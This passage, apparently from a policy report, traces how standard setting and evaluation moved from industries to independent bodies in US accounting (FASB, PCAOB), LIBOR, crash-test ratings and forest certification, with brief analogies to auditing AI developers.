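
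Wheat's group also considered giving the job to a government agency. Supporters argued that accounting standards had the effect of law and should come from a body answerable to Congress and free of conflicts of interest. The group replied that politicians could put more pressure on an agency than on a private board, and cited what Congress had just done over the investment credit. It added that many businesses did not report to the SEC, so a transfer would leave the country with two sets of standards unless the SEC gained wider powers. An institute that wanted to keep its influence had appointed the group, but the SEC and the two main stock exchanges also preferred a private board.

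The group proposed replacing the Board with a smaller one whose members would do nothing else:

| | Accounting Principles Board | The Wheat group's plan for FASB |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 18, all from the AICPA | Seven, including four accountants from public practice |
| Time and pay | Part-time and unpaid | Full-time, at $75,000 to $100,000 a year |
| Other business ties | Members kept their jobs | None during their term |
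| Who appoints them | The AICPA's president, with its directors' approval | Trustees of a separate foundation |
| Votes needed for a standard | Two-thirds | Five of seven |
| Annual cost | About $2.8 million, mostly in donated time | $2.5 million to $3 million |

Full-time members could work on a problem without interruption from a second job, and they would have no partners to answer to during their five-year term, renewable once. But the group expected most of them to return to business, practice or teaching afterwards, so a member could still worry about a future employer. It accepted that risk because limited terms would keep members in touch with everyday business.

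The nine trustees would raise the money and appoint the board members but have no part in daily operations. This only partly separated the people who paid for standards from those who wrote them. One trustee would be the AICPA's president, and the institute's directors would appoint the other eight. Four of those eight would be accountants in public practice, and the directors would choose the other four from names submitted by associations of company finance staff, financial analysts and accounting teachers.

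The voting rules gave outsiders some protection. Most decisions needed the votes of six of the nine trustees, so the five accountants (the president and the four practitioners) could not make them alone. On the new board, the four members from public practice would need at least one more vote to pass a standard. If the other three members all came from elsewhere, they could block a standard by voting together.

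### What the profession gave up, and why

The AICPA adopted the plan in 1972, and FASB began work in 1973. That year, according to Zeff, the SEC officially expressed support for the accounting standard setter for the first time. It announced in a release that it would regard FASB's standards as having authoritative support and contrary practices as having none. AICPA members also adopted an ethics rule, Rule 203, which barred auditors from certifying that accounts followed accepted principles if the accounts departed materially from the official standards, unless unusual circumstances would have made compliance misleading.

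The power to write accounting standards moved to FASB, and the consequences of ignoring them became more serious. Audit firms still ran the evaluation and examined the evidence, and companies still published the results. The AICPA kept the power to write auditing standards.

The profession probably agreed in large part because it kept that second rulebook. Wheat's group had considered making the standard setter an official self-regulatory organisation, like the National Association of Securities Dealers, but objected that the SEC might then supervise the profession's auditing and ethics rules too. It also rejected a plan to have the SEC adopt each standard as a formal rule. The AICPA avoided a transfer that could have gone much further by giving up control of accounting standards to a private board it had helped design.

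The cost of the new board, FASB, was modest given that the firms of the old Board's members were already contributing time and expenses worth about $2.1 million a year. The trustees could start with voluntary contributions, and one large firm, Haskins & Sells, offered $1 million over five years. This helped FASB get started, but the board still relied on donations from firms with an interest in its rules.

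Independence could also protect the standards in court. In 1959 several electric utilities sued to stop the AICPA from publishing an interpretation that would have increased the liabilities on their balance sheets. They lost, but Wheat's group believed that a board whose members had no commercial interest in the outcome would be even harder to challenge, including under antitrust law.

Companies also had reasons to support the change. The Financial Executives Institute, an association of corporate finance officers, endorsed the concept in April 1972, as Beresford notes in *The explosion of accounting standards*. Its members would have a say in choosing trustees, and an executive could join FASB without an accounting licence. One member of the old Board objected that this was like letting a baseball batter call the balls and strikes. Wheat's group answered that the batter could reasonably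 help write the rules as long as someone else applied them. That answer is only partly convincing, because a favourable rule can be worth far more to a company than one lenient decision by its auditor.

The self-regulation model in the previous section predicts that an industry body will tighten its rules to keep the government out. The accountants went further and gave up the power to write accounting standards. The SEC had told them that it did not want to write the standards itself, so they were responding less to a planned takeover than to the risk that their own board would keep losing support.

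Zeff finds that the SEC's regard for the standard setter rose after 1973 and that the two worked together with mutual respect. The new board had more staff and money as well as more independence, so this finding doesn't show how much the independence contributed to the change. The SEC could still overrule the board, as it did over oil and gas accounting in 1978, and companies later turned to Congress for help against the board.

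### Audit oversight after Enron

The AICPA kept control of audit standards for another three decades. In 1977, after criticism in Congress, it set up a peer review programme for firms that audited listed companies. Every three years, one audit firm examined another's quality controls. A Public Oversight Board of prominent outsiders monitored the programme, but the reviewed firms funded the board through their section of the AICPA, and the board had no power to discipline anyone.

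The profession accepted more evaluation but kept control of it, which is close to what the self-regulation model predicts. In 2000 the Public Oversight Board planned to check whether the large firms were obeying the rules against owning shares in their clients, but the AICPA section told the Board it would not pay for the work.

The energy company Enron reported a large loss in October 2001, corrected several years of past profits in November and went bankrupt in December. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed documents about the audit. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, by Deloitte & Touche, another of the largest firms. In January 2002, the SEC's chairman proposed a new private oversight body without consulting the Public Oversight Board, which then voted to dissolve itself.

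The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2002 that left many of the details to the SEC. A Senate committee approved a stricter bill by Senator Paul Sarbanes on 18 June. A week later WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen had also audited, disclosed that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments, which made its profits look much higher. The Senate passed its bill without opposition in July, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. WorldCom's collapse built support for the stricter bill, which was ready because senators had held hearings and drafted it earlier that year.

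The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under SEC supervision. The main differences from FASB concern who appoints the members and who pays:

- The SEC appoints five full-time members after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Exactly two must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If the chair is one of them, he or she must not have practised for at least five years before the appointment.
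- Members may not receive money from audit firms, apart from fixed payments such as pensions.
- Listed companies pay most of the budget through a compulsory fee, and larger companies pay more. Stockbrokers have also paid since a 2010 change in the law.
- The SEC must approve the budget and the auditing standards.

Far more authority moved in 2002 than in 1973. The PCAOB writes the auditing standards for listed companies and can demand documents and testimony from audit firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. It can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies. It publishes its inspection reports, but must keep criticism of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

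In April 2003 the PCAOB adopted the AICPA's existing auditing standards as interim rules because it needed something to enforce while it wrote its own. The AICPA still writes the standards for audits of private companies. Public companies still choose and pay their auditors, although the Act moved that decision from managers to a committee of independent directors.

Sarbanes-Oxley also strengthened FASB. Congress told the SEC to designate an accounting standard setter, as Zeff recounts, and replaced voluntary donations with a compulsory fee on listed companies. Companies and audit firms that disliked a standard could therefore no longer withhold their contributions.

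The PCAOB has since become a model for proposals about AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the accreditation of firms auditing AI developers. The government would give final approval to its standards. This body would have much less to build on than the PCAOB, which Congress created to supervise an established profession with thousands of trained auditors and a full set of standards to borrow.

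### LIBOR and the power over evidence

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow from one another without collateral. Lenders used it to set payments on mortgages, company loans and derivatives, in contracts worth at least $300 trillion by one official estimate. The same five powers apply to this measurement as to a safety rule. The definition of the rate was the standard, and the daily calculation was the evaluation.

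The British Bankers' Association ran LIBOR from 1986. Every working day, a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow in various currencies for various periods, whether or not they had borrowed anything. To limit the effect of outliers, the calculation dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest.

Dropping the highest and lowest submissions gave LIBOR limited protection, because a bank could move the rate even when its own submission was excluded. Suppose 16 banks submit rates from 2.01% to 2.16%, each 0.01 percentage points above the last. Dropping four at each end leaves 2.05% to 2.12%, which average 2.085%. Now suppose the bank that submitted 2.16% falsely submits 2.01% instead. Its submission is still excluded, but the middle eight are now 2.04% to 2.11%, which average 2.075%. That difference of 0.01 percentage points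 changes the payments on $100 billion of three-month contracts by about $2.5 million.

In April 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported that some bankers suspected other banks of submitting low figures for LIBOR so as not to look short of money. The British Bankers' Association reviewed LIBOR that year and kept the basic method. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million over false submissions. Some of the submissions had helped its traders' positions, and others had made the bank look healthier during the financial crisis.

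The government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior financial regulator, to investigate. In September 2012 he recommended that the association hand LIBOR to a new administrator under statutory regulation. He also wanted banks to support their submissions with records of actual transactions, and manipulation to become a crime. He decided against replacing the rate immediately because so many contracts depended on it. The association did not resist, and its members voted in February 2013 to give up LIBOR.

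A company owned by Intercontinental Exchange, which runs financial markets, took over the administration of LIBOR from the banks' association in February 2014. The company controlled the submission rules, calculation and publication, while the regulator could penalise both it and the banks for misconduct. Four of the five powers had left the association, but the panel banks still supplied the evidence for the rate.

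The new administrator could compare a bank's submission with its recent loans only if it had made some, and banks had done much less unsecured lending to one another since the financial crisis. In a speech in July 2017, Andrew Bailey, who headed the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, cited one currency and loan period for which about a dozen banks submitted rates every day. Together, those banks had carried out only 15 transactions of a suitable size in 2016. Honest banks still had to guess, and many were no longer comfortable doing so. Bailey announced that the regulator would not persuade or compel banks to continue submitting rates after 2021.

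Central banks had meanwhile been preparing rates that did not rely on banks' estimates. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing the Secured Overnight Financing Rate in April 2018. It calculates the rate from overnight loans backed by US government debt, a market with hundreds of billions of dollars of transactions a day. The Bank of England reformed its own overnight rate, SONIA, in the same month. Most LIBOR rates stopped at the end of 2021, and panel banks made their last submissions for the dollar rates in June 2023.

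Replacing estimates with records of trades removed the discretion that Barclays had abused, but it also changed what the rate measured. The new dollar rate is based on secured loans, so it does not rise as LIBOR did when lenders become nervous about banks. Some regional American banks disliked this because their borrowing costs could rise in a crisis while the interest on their loans to customers did not.

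### From scandal to transfer

How long each transfer took depends on where one starts counting:

| Case | First warning | Event that prompted action | New body takes over | Time from first warning | Time from prompting event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting rules | SEC declines to back the Board, January 1963 | AICPA conference, January 1971 | FASB, July 1973 | 10½ years | 2½ years |
| Audit oversight | Enron's losses, October 2001 | WorldCom's disclosure, June 2002 | PCAOB, April 2003 | 1½ years | 10 months |
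| LIBOR | Press reports, April 2008 | Barclays settlement, June 2012 | New administrator, February 2014 | Almost 6 years | 19 months |

These dates involve some judgement. The investment credit dispute was a defeat for the Board rather than a scandal, and the pressure on it built up gradually. The transfer of audit oversight took about 25 years if counted from the congressional criticism that led to peer review in 1977. Counted from the event that prompted it, each change took between ten months and two and a half years, but three cases are too few to establish a normal range.

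The long delays came before a public authority or the incumbent decided that the existing arrangement could not continue. During that time, incumbents offered smaller changes that left them in control. The AICPA told its members to disclose departures from the Board's opinions and later introduced peer review, and the bankers' association reviewed its own rate. The transfer was fastest in the case where a legislature already had a detailed bill when the decisive scandal broke.

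In the LIBOR case, control over the evidence used to set the rate took longest to move from the banks. A new administrator was in place 19 months after the Barclays settlement, but banks continued to estimate dollar rates until 2023, 11 years after the settlement. Changing the administrator required a new contract and some regulation. Ending the use of banks' estimates took longer because it required a different rate, and every lender and borrower whose contract outlasted LIBOR needed a way to switch to it.

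## Transfer by publishing test results: car crash ratings

In the accounting, audit and LIBOR cases, a public authority backed the body that took over. In car safety, testing organisations instead bought cars, crashed them under identical conditions and published scores that buyers could compare. A bad score did not stop anyone from selling the car. The law still set a minimum, but a high score became the standard that engineers designed for.

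### Three rating programmes

The first US federal safety standards for cars took effect in 1968. Every new car had to meet them, so a buyer could not use them to tell a very safe car from one that barely passed. In 1978 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency responsible for the standards, launched the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). The agency crashed cars head-on into a wall at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the legal test. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so these crashes involved about 36% more energy.

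NHTSA at first published its crash-dummy readings as numbers, which few buyers could interpret. An 18-month study, summarised in *The New Car Assessment Program* (1994), found that consumers and journalists wanted simpler results that they could compare. From model year 1994, the agency replaced the numbers with star ratings.

In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began to rate cars in a different crash test. It ran them at 40 mph into a barrier that covered only 40% of their width, on the driver's side. The whole front of a car shares the load when it hits a wall squarely, but in this test one side had to absorb most of the energy, so the cabin was more likely to collapse. IIHS rated each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. At first, about half of the vehicles earned marginal or poor ratings, according to IIHS's *Who we are*.

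European law in the mid-1990s required only one full-scale crash test, which checked little more than whether the steering column was pushed toward the driver. *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016) describes how European governments had jointly developed better tests for future legislation. The British transport department based a rating programme, Euro NCAP, on these tests. Sweden's road administration, an international federation of motoring clubs and a consumer testing group joined in November 1996. Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, in February 1997.

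New European crash-test laws, which the industry also opposed, took effect after Euro NCAP began rating cars. They applied to new designs from October 1998 but not to existing ones until October 2003, according to a British minister (Hansard, 1998). Euro NCAP could rate any car already on sale, so it began rating existing designs more than six years before the law covered them.

### How Euro NCAP tested a car

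*Development of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP)* (Hobbs and McDonough, 1998) describes how Euro NCAP chose and tested cars. It picked the best-selling version of a model and usually bought two anonymously from dealers, so that the manufacturer could not prepare a special car. It used one for the frontal crash and the other for the pedestrian and side tests.

In the frontal test, the car hit a block at 64 km/h with 40% of its width. The block's honeycomb face crushed on impact, much as the front of another car would. The upcoming legal test used the same set-up at 56 km/h. Hobbs and McDonough estimated that the Euro NCAP test was about as severe as a crash between two similar cars at 55 km/h, and that crashes up to this severity accounted for just under half of serious and fatal casualties. A test equivalent to such a crash at 60 km/h would have covered about two-thirds,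 so the organisers could have justified a harsher test.

Instruments in two adult dummies recorded the forces on the head, neck, chest and legs. The scoring worked in four steps:

1. Each of four body regions earned up to four points. For the chest, compression of 22 mm or less earned all four and 50 mm or more earned none, with a sliding scale in between. A reading of 36 mm would therefore earn two points, if the other chest measurement was no worse.
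2. Inspectors examined the wreck and deducted points for dangers that the dummies might have missed. If the driver's chest had hit the steering wheel, the two points became one.
3. If the front passenger did worse than the driver in any body region, the passenger's score counted.
4. The side test added four more body regions, which made a maximum of 32 points. Euro NCAP converted the total into as many as four stars.

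Euro NCAP added up points for different parts of the body, so a car could score well overall despite a dangerous result for one of them. In the first two rounds, several cars earned respectable totals despite protecting the chest poorly in the side test. From the third round, published in May 1998, Euro NCAP put a line through a car's last star if the readings were poor for a part of the body where an injury could kill.

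Manufacturers could watch the test, receive all the data and raise concerns at a meeting before publication. If a dispute remained, Euro NCAP could repeat the test, and only the second result would count. The manufacturer could not keep the results secret.

### The dispute over four stars

None of the first seven cars tested earned four stars. The Ford Fiesta was among the best with three, and the Rover 100 got one. Rover stopped selling the 100 within months, according to The AA's *Euro NCAP*, but the car's basic design dated from 1980 and Rover would probably have dropped it soon anyway.

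Car manufacturers attacked the programme. The AA, a British motoring organisation, recalled in *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) that they said cars would have to be like "battering rams" to pass. The manufacturers also said that the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars. In July 1997, five months after the first results, the Volvo S40 was the only one of 13 family cars in that round to earn four stars (Euro NCAP, 1997).

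Van Ratingen and colleagues, most of whom worked for Euro NCAP or its member organisations, cite the S40 as an example of how quickly manufacturers can respond to a new challenge, but its score is better evidence that the manufacturers' claim had been wrong from the start. The car was already on sale when the first results came out, and five months is enough time to modify a car but not to design a new one.

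Volvo's result also made it harder for manufacturers to oppose the ratings as a group. A company with the best score in its class has a reason to advertise it, even if its trade association calls the test unfair. Hobbs and McDonough reported that by 1998 many manufacturers privately described four stars as a design requirement for new models. Renault made safety a priority after its Laguna earned only three stars, according to evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*. Euro NCAP then raised the maximum to five stars, and in June 2001 a new Laguna became the first car to earn all five.

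Some of the industry's other criticisms were more reasonable. Euro NCAP could not afford to test every car in a class, so a buyer might find no score for a model. Manufacturers also pointed out that they ran many more kinds of crash test themselves. Hobbs and McDonough conceded the first point, but replied to the second that some companies tested much less than others and that consumers could not see the results.

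### Ratings and death rates

Scores improved in all three programmes. Nearly every vehicle has earned a good rating in the original IIHS test since model year 2013. Insurance Journal's *Institute's Revamp of Crash Tests Puts Manufacturers in Driver's Seat* (2006) compares three designs of the Mitsubishi Galant. The 1999 car's cabin deformed much less than its predecessor's, and the 2004 car's cabin hardly deformed. Better scores matter only if they also mean fewer deaths on the road.

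A car's death rate depends heavily on who drives it. Young men, for example, tend to drive fast cars and crash often, however well built the cars are. Kahane (1994), in a study for NHTSA, avoided this problem by comparing two cars in the same head-on collision. He found 396 collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and both cars matched a model that NCAP had tested. He then calculated how many drivers would be expected to die in each group of cars, given the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex.

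In 125 of these collisions, one car's chest reading in the test was worse than a chosen cut-off and the other's was better. Kahane expected 68.2 drivers to die in the worse-scoring cars, but 80 did. He expected 77.6 to die in the better-scoring cars, and 74 did. After adjusting for expected deaths, the risk in the better-scoring cars was 19% lower than in the worse-scoring cars, because (74/80) ÷ (77.6/68.2) is 0.81. When he combined the head, chest and leg readings, the difference was 20% to 25%.

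*Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) summarises similar comparisons by IIHS researchers. Van Ratingen and colleagues cite a Swedish and Australian study of Euro NCAP scores.

| Test | Crashes studied | Result for better-rated cars |
|---|---|---|
| US NCAP, full width | Head-on, good scores against poor | Risk of driver death 20–25% lower |
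| IIHS, 40% overlap | Head-on, good against poor | Odds of driver death 74% lower |
| IIHS, side | Side crashes, good against poor | Risk of driver death 70% lower |
| IIHS, 25% overlap | Frontal crashes, good against poor | Risk of driver death 12% lower |
| Euro NCAP | Between two cars, three or four stars against two or no rating | About 30% "safer" |

All five results are in the same direction, but their size is uncertain. The 74% figure has a margin of error from 28% to 91%. The same study found a difference of only 34% across all types of crash, which could have been due to chance. Another IIHS analysis, based on 14 years of crashes, found a 46% reduction for the same test.

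*Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no link between IIHS side ratings and deaths among 172 adults in the back seats of rated vehicles. The sample was small and came only from fatal crashes, so it is weak evidence against the ratings. However, most of the favourable results are for drivers.

Between model years 1979–82 and 1987–91, the share of cars with a poor combined NCAP score fell from 49% to 9%, and the risk of death for belted drivers in head-on collisions fell by 24%. These comparisons cannot show how much of the improvement the ratings caused, and Kahane said his study did not address that question.

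Schumacher and colleagues go further and estimate that the IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. For each test and year, they used this formula:

lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

D is the number of deaths in the relevant kind of crash. E is the proportion by which the death rate is lower in vehicles with a good rating. G is the share of rated vehicles on the road with a good rating that year, and G₀ is the share at the start. Suppose 1,000 people die, a good rating cuts the death rate by 20%, and the share of good vehicles has risen from 10% to 60%. The formula gives 114 lives saved, because about 1,114 people would have died with the original mix of vehicles.

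The calculation attributes the whole rise in good ratings to the tests, apart from an adjustment for some features such as side airbags. It also doesn't adjust death rates for drivers' age and sex or for vehicle weight. The researchers did separate people who wore seat belts from those who didn't, because belt use was lower in the worse-rated vehicles, and this alone reduced their estimate by more than 4,500. Adjusting for other differences between drivers might reduce it further.

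IIHS was also measuring the value of its own work. A 2024 NHTSA report on vehicle safety technology was more cautious. Except for the first few years of NCAP, it did not credit either testing programme with a specific number of lives saved, because it had already counted improvements made at the same time.

### Designing for the test

Once manufacturers know exactly how a test works, they can raise a car's score without making it equally safe in other crashes. Hobbs and McDonough saw signs of this in Euro NCAP's second year. Some manufacturers fitted "pelvis pushers", parts that moved the dummy's hips in a side crash and might take pressure off its chest without doing the same for a person.

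The dummies also missed some hazards to knees. They always sat in the same position, so their knees hit the same small areas of the dashboard. Manufacturers generally kept those areas free of hard parts, according to van Ratingen and colleagues, but real people's knees can hit almost any part within reach. Euro NCAP's inspectors therefore checked everywhere knees could reach and deducted points for hazards the dummies had missed.

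The clearest example came from IIHS. By 2012 nearly all vehicles did well in its 40% overlap test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS introduced a test in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier, which can miss the main energy-absorbing beams. Some vehicles that had won its Top Safety Pick award now earned poor ratings, as The Autopian's *A New Crash-Test Is Kicking Automakers’ Butts* recounts, and manufacturers redesigned them at considerable cost.

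Some companies strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating on that side. Starting with the driver's side made some sense because a car always has a driver, but a front passenger can be in the same kind of crash. IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and combined the two sides into a single rating in 2024.

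This episode is also some of the best evidence that ratings change how manufacturers build cars. Generally better engineering or a new legal minimum would be unlikely to strengthen only one side of a vehicle. The manufacturers had responded to the test itself, as AI developers can when they train models to do well on public benchmarks.

The original IIHS test had a dummy only in the driver's seat. Edwards, Jagtap and Jermakian found in *Development of Rear-Seat Occupant Safety Metrics* that safety in the back seat had similarly fallen behind safety in the front. They ran 32 crashes with a dummy the size of a small woman in the rear seat to work out how to measure the difference, and IIHS added rear-seat protection to the test in 2022.

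### Who paid for the tests

American taxpayers paid for NCAP, and insurers paid for IIHS. IIHS (2026) puts the insurers' contributions at $600 million over the period of its lives-saved study. Insurers pay claims when people are hurt, so they gain from safer cars regardless of who makes them. They could also keep funding tests that embarrassed a large manufacturer, while a trade association of car companies would have found that difficult.

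Euro NCAP started with money from governments, the European Commission, motoring clubs and consumer groups. It also let manufacturers pay for tests of cars it had not chosen, or of versions with optional safety equipment. This gave manufacturers much less influence than the auditee-pays model, in which a firm chooses and pays its own evaluator. Euro NCAP applied the same criteria to these tests, published the results whether they were good or bad, and made sure that the manufacturer had not specially prepared the car.

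Paying gave a company some influence over which cars got a rating. Euro NCAP let each sponsor choose the model it paid to test (Euro NCAP, 2015), so a manufacturer could submit cars it expected to do well. Member organisations could limit this problem by nominating the other models, if they had enough money to do so.

### Conditions that made publication work

The testers could buy cars from dealers, so they did not need anyone's permission to get the evidence. Victorian boiler inspectors, by contrast, needed the owner to shut the boiler down, and LIBOR's administrator relied on the banks for figures. An outside body cannot buy an AI model that its developer has not released.

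A score also has to mean the same thing for every product. Euro NCAP used one procedure for all manufacturers but compared cars only within a size class, because people in a heavy car have an advantage in a crash with a lighter one. A large car and a small one with the same number of stars were therefore not equally safe.

Buyers and insurers cared about the scores because they or their customers might be in the car. Ratings worked much less well for pedestrians, who do not choose the car that hits them. Euro NCAP tested pedestrian protection from the beginning, but around its tenth anniversary only one car had earned four stars for it and fewer than 7% had earned three, according to the European Commission.

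In 2009 Euro NCAP replaced its separate ratings with one overall rating, and a car could not get the top score if it did badly on pedestrian protection. Pedestrian scores then improved markedly. The EU adopted a new law on pedestrian safety in the same year, so the new rating does not explain all of the improvement. But it meant that drivers' demand for five-star cars also helped protect people outside them.

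Testers also had to be able to change the test once most cars did well. The US government programme was slow to do this. By 2005 its scores differed so little between cars that manufacturers had little reason to improve further, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Vehicle Safety*. In *Testimony of Joan Claybrook*, Claybrook, who ran NHTSA when it launched the programme, called it embarrassing that many foreign versions had become more comprehensive.

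A crash test becomes less useful as cars improve. Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes* describes an IIHS study of people who were seriously hurt in frontal crashes while wearing seat belts. Only 6% had been in the type of full-width impact that NCAP simulated. The test had helped make cars good at protecting people in that type of crash, so most of the remaining injuries came from other frontal crashes. Euro NCAP now typically updates its procedures every two years.

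IIHS stopped testing roof strength in 2022, when virtually all vehicles were earning good ratings, and said federal rules had become similar to its own. Yet Schumacher and colleagues place the federal minimum near the bottom of the institute's marginal range. If they are right, nearly every manufacturer was building roofs much stronger than the law required by the time the rating ended.

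## How incumbents respond: rival standards and reformed self-regulation

Car manufacturers publicly attacked Euro NCAP's tests and then designed their cars to do well in them, since they had few alternatives. Other incumbents have had more options. They can withhold evidence, sue or lobby, create a rival standard, join the new standards body, or reform their own.

Withholding evidence works only if the independent body needs the incumbent's help to get it. Boiler inspectors needed that help, but crash testers could get their evidence without it. Lawsuits and lobbying have had mixed results. The electric utilities that sued the accounting institute in 1959 lost, while Congress ended the dispute over the investment credit by letting companies keep the method they preferred. Timber companies and forest owners kept much of their industry's authority by setting up rival standards, and American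 securities dealers kept much of theirs by reforming the association that regulated them.

### A forest standard without governments

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention. Many leading environmental groups then turned to certification (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007, *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*). In 1993 environmental groups, retailers and other organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). An outside auditor checks whether a forest meets the FSC's rules. Further certificates track the wood through sawmills and factories, so the finished product can carry a label.

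Until then, timber companies had largely decided for themselves, within the law, what counted as responsible logging. The FSC's voting rules limited their influence over the new standard by ensuring that they could never outvote everyone else. Lawson and Cashore explain in *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification* that the FSC has an economic, a social and an environmental chamber, each with a third of the votes at the international level. Developing and developed countries have equal weight within each chamber.

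The FSC wrote ten international principles, and regional groups turned them into detailed rules. No government required anyone to follow these rules, so a forest owner who ignored them would lose nothing unless buyers cared.

### Pressure on retailers

People buying a plank or a door seldom ask how the forest was logged, so campaigners targeted the shops. The Rainforest Action Network led more than a year of protests at stores of Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, and investors filed a shareholder resolution. In August 1999 the chief executive promised that by the end of 2002 the company would stop selling wood from endangered areas and would give preference to certified wood, according to *Home Depot’s Endangered Forest Policy* (2004) by Trillium Asset Management, one of the investors behind the resolution.

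Home Depot was a powerful gatekeeper, with close to 10% of the world lumber market according to Herrera's *RAN30*, a history on the campaigners' own website. But it could not inspect forests around the world. Jarvis, a Home Depot product manager, wrote in a short article, *Certified*, that it was nearly impossible to verify environmental claims on site, and gave this as the reason for recognising the FSC. The retailer Lowe's and two large home builders made similar promises in 2000, according to newspaper reports cited in *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2003).

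These promises created demand for certified wood, but a preference for "certified" wood does not specify which certificates count. The industry's own certification schemes competed to meet that demand.

### The industry's schemes

The American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s. Its early rules left companies much of the choice about how to meet them. The Canadian pulp and paper association helped to develop a separate Canadian standard. In Europe, forest owners set up the Pan European Forest Certification scheme in 1999, which later became the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). PEFC endorses national schemes (PROFOR, 2013). SFI is now its member for the United States and Canada, according to PEFC's *Statistics, facts & figures* (2025).

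*Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) compares the contest between the FSC and its rivals in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden. The industry sometimes split. In Sweden, the big forest companies joined the FSC, while associations of small forest owners left the talks and helped to start the European rival. A large exporter has foreign customers who may insist on a particular label, whereas a family with 50 hectares sells to the nearest mill and has more reason to worry about the cost of an audit.

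Home Depot now recognises certificates from the FSC, SFI and PEFC, according to Sustainability Magazine's *How The Home Depot Became a Leader in Sustainable Forestry*. Since 2018 it has also required FSC certification for wood from the Amazon and Congo basins, Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands. The retailer therefore insists on the independent standard where it thinks the risk of deforestation is highest and accepts the industry-founded ones elsewhere. For an American supplier, the choice between the schemes depends mostly on cost. Under the coordination model, two standards should coexist in this situation, because users of either can sell to the same buyers.

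### A company that joined and partly left

J.D. Irving, a family-owned company in New Brunswick, Canada, was one of the first large North American forest companies to support the FSC. It managed over 2 million hectares of woodland and supplied Home Depot. Critics had attacked its pesticide use and clearcutting (felling every tree in an area). Lawson and Cashore found that Irving wanted to answer its critics by adopting the standard most environmental groups supported, and to distinguish itself from competitors that preferred industry schemes.

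Irving had forest certified in New Brunswick in October 1998 and in Maine in June 2000. This fits the forum-shopping model, in which a distrusted firm accepts a strict certifier because an easier one would not convince anybody.

The FSC's regional groups then had to write detailed rules. In Canada's Maritime provinces, the group included some of Irving's strongest critics. Opponents of pesticide spraying believed the authorities had shut them out for decades. Small woodlot owners had long complained about the prices large companies paid them, and the Mi'kmaq claimed treaty rights over public land where companies such as Irving cut timber. The group had to decide by consensus and had agreed on few procedures for cases where it could not. Irving felt excluded and withdrew its support in the Maritimes.

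In the north-eastern United States, the same company faced similar forests and pests but stayed. The regional group had settled its voting rules early, its environmental members were used to negotiating with landowners, and a respected land-management company with an FSC certificate was a moderating influence.

Lawson and Cashore argue that conflicts from ordinary politics spill over into private standard setting. Groups that have failed for years to win over a government will use a new forum to contain the industry, and a company that joined voluntarily can leave. Irving had an alternative in ISO 14001, a general environmental management standard that contains no rules on how to manage a forest. Most large forest companies in the Maritimes obtained certificates under it.

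### Convergence in the rules

SFI made its 1990s rules more systematic and introduced audits by outside certifiers. In 2000, the year after Home Depot's promise, the trade association put the programme under a board that included other interests. SFI became a separate non-profit in 2007, and its board now has equal numbers of seats for economic, social and environmental interests, much like the FSC's chambers. However, equal seats do not guarantee equal influence, because much depends on who chooses the environmental members.

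Lawson and Cashore report that the FSC also changed, making some of its principles more acceptable to industry. In their 2003 article, Cashore and colleagues describe the tension this caused. To become more than a niche scheme, the FSC had to attract forest companies without losing the environmental groups that gave it credibility. They also argue that the FSC affected forestry partly by influencing its competitors' rules. If so, the area it has certified understates its influence.

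Some of the rules still differed widely. In 2001, SFI suggested keeping clearcuts below 120 acres (about 49 hectares), while the FSC generally discouraged clearcutting, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Coming to a Store Near You* (2001).

Researchers disagreed for years about whether this kind of competition makes standards stricter or weaker. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, argue that they were often measuring different things. They separate three:

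- scope, meaning which issues a standard covers;
- prescriptiveness, meaning how far it tells a firm exactly what to do;
- performance level, meaning how demanding the required result is.

For example, a standard that mentions streams has a wider scope than one that doesn't. A rule that loggers must leave a strip of trees beside every stream is more prescriptive than advice to "consider" water quality. Widening the strip from 10 metres to 30 raises the performance level.

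Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the American FSC and SFI standards on 48 environmental and social issues between 2008 and 2016. Both standards became more prescriptive, but the FSC's changed more, a pattern they call "upwardly divergent". The FSC's new requirements were more likely to cost firms money, while many of SFI's may even have benefited them. Competition had therefore not started a race to the bottom, but SFI was not catching up with the FSC.

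The comparison covers only what the standards require, so it cannot show what happened in the forests. PROFOR noted in 2013 that vague objectives and a lack of trained staff made the effects of certification hard to evaluate.

### How much forest each scheme covers

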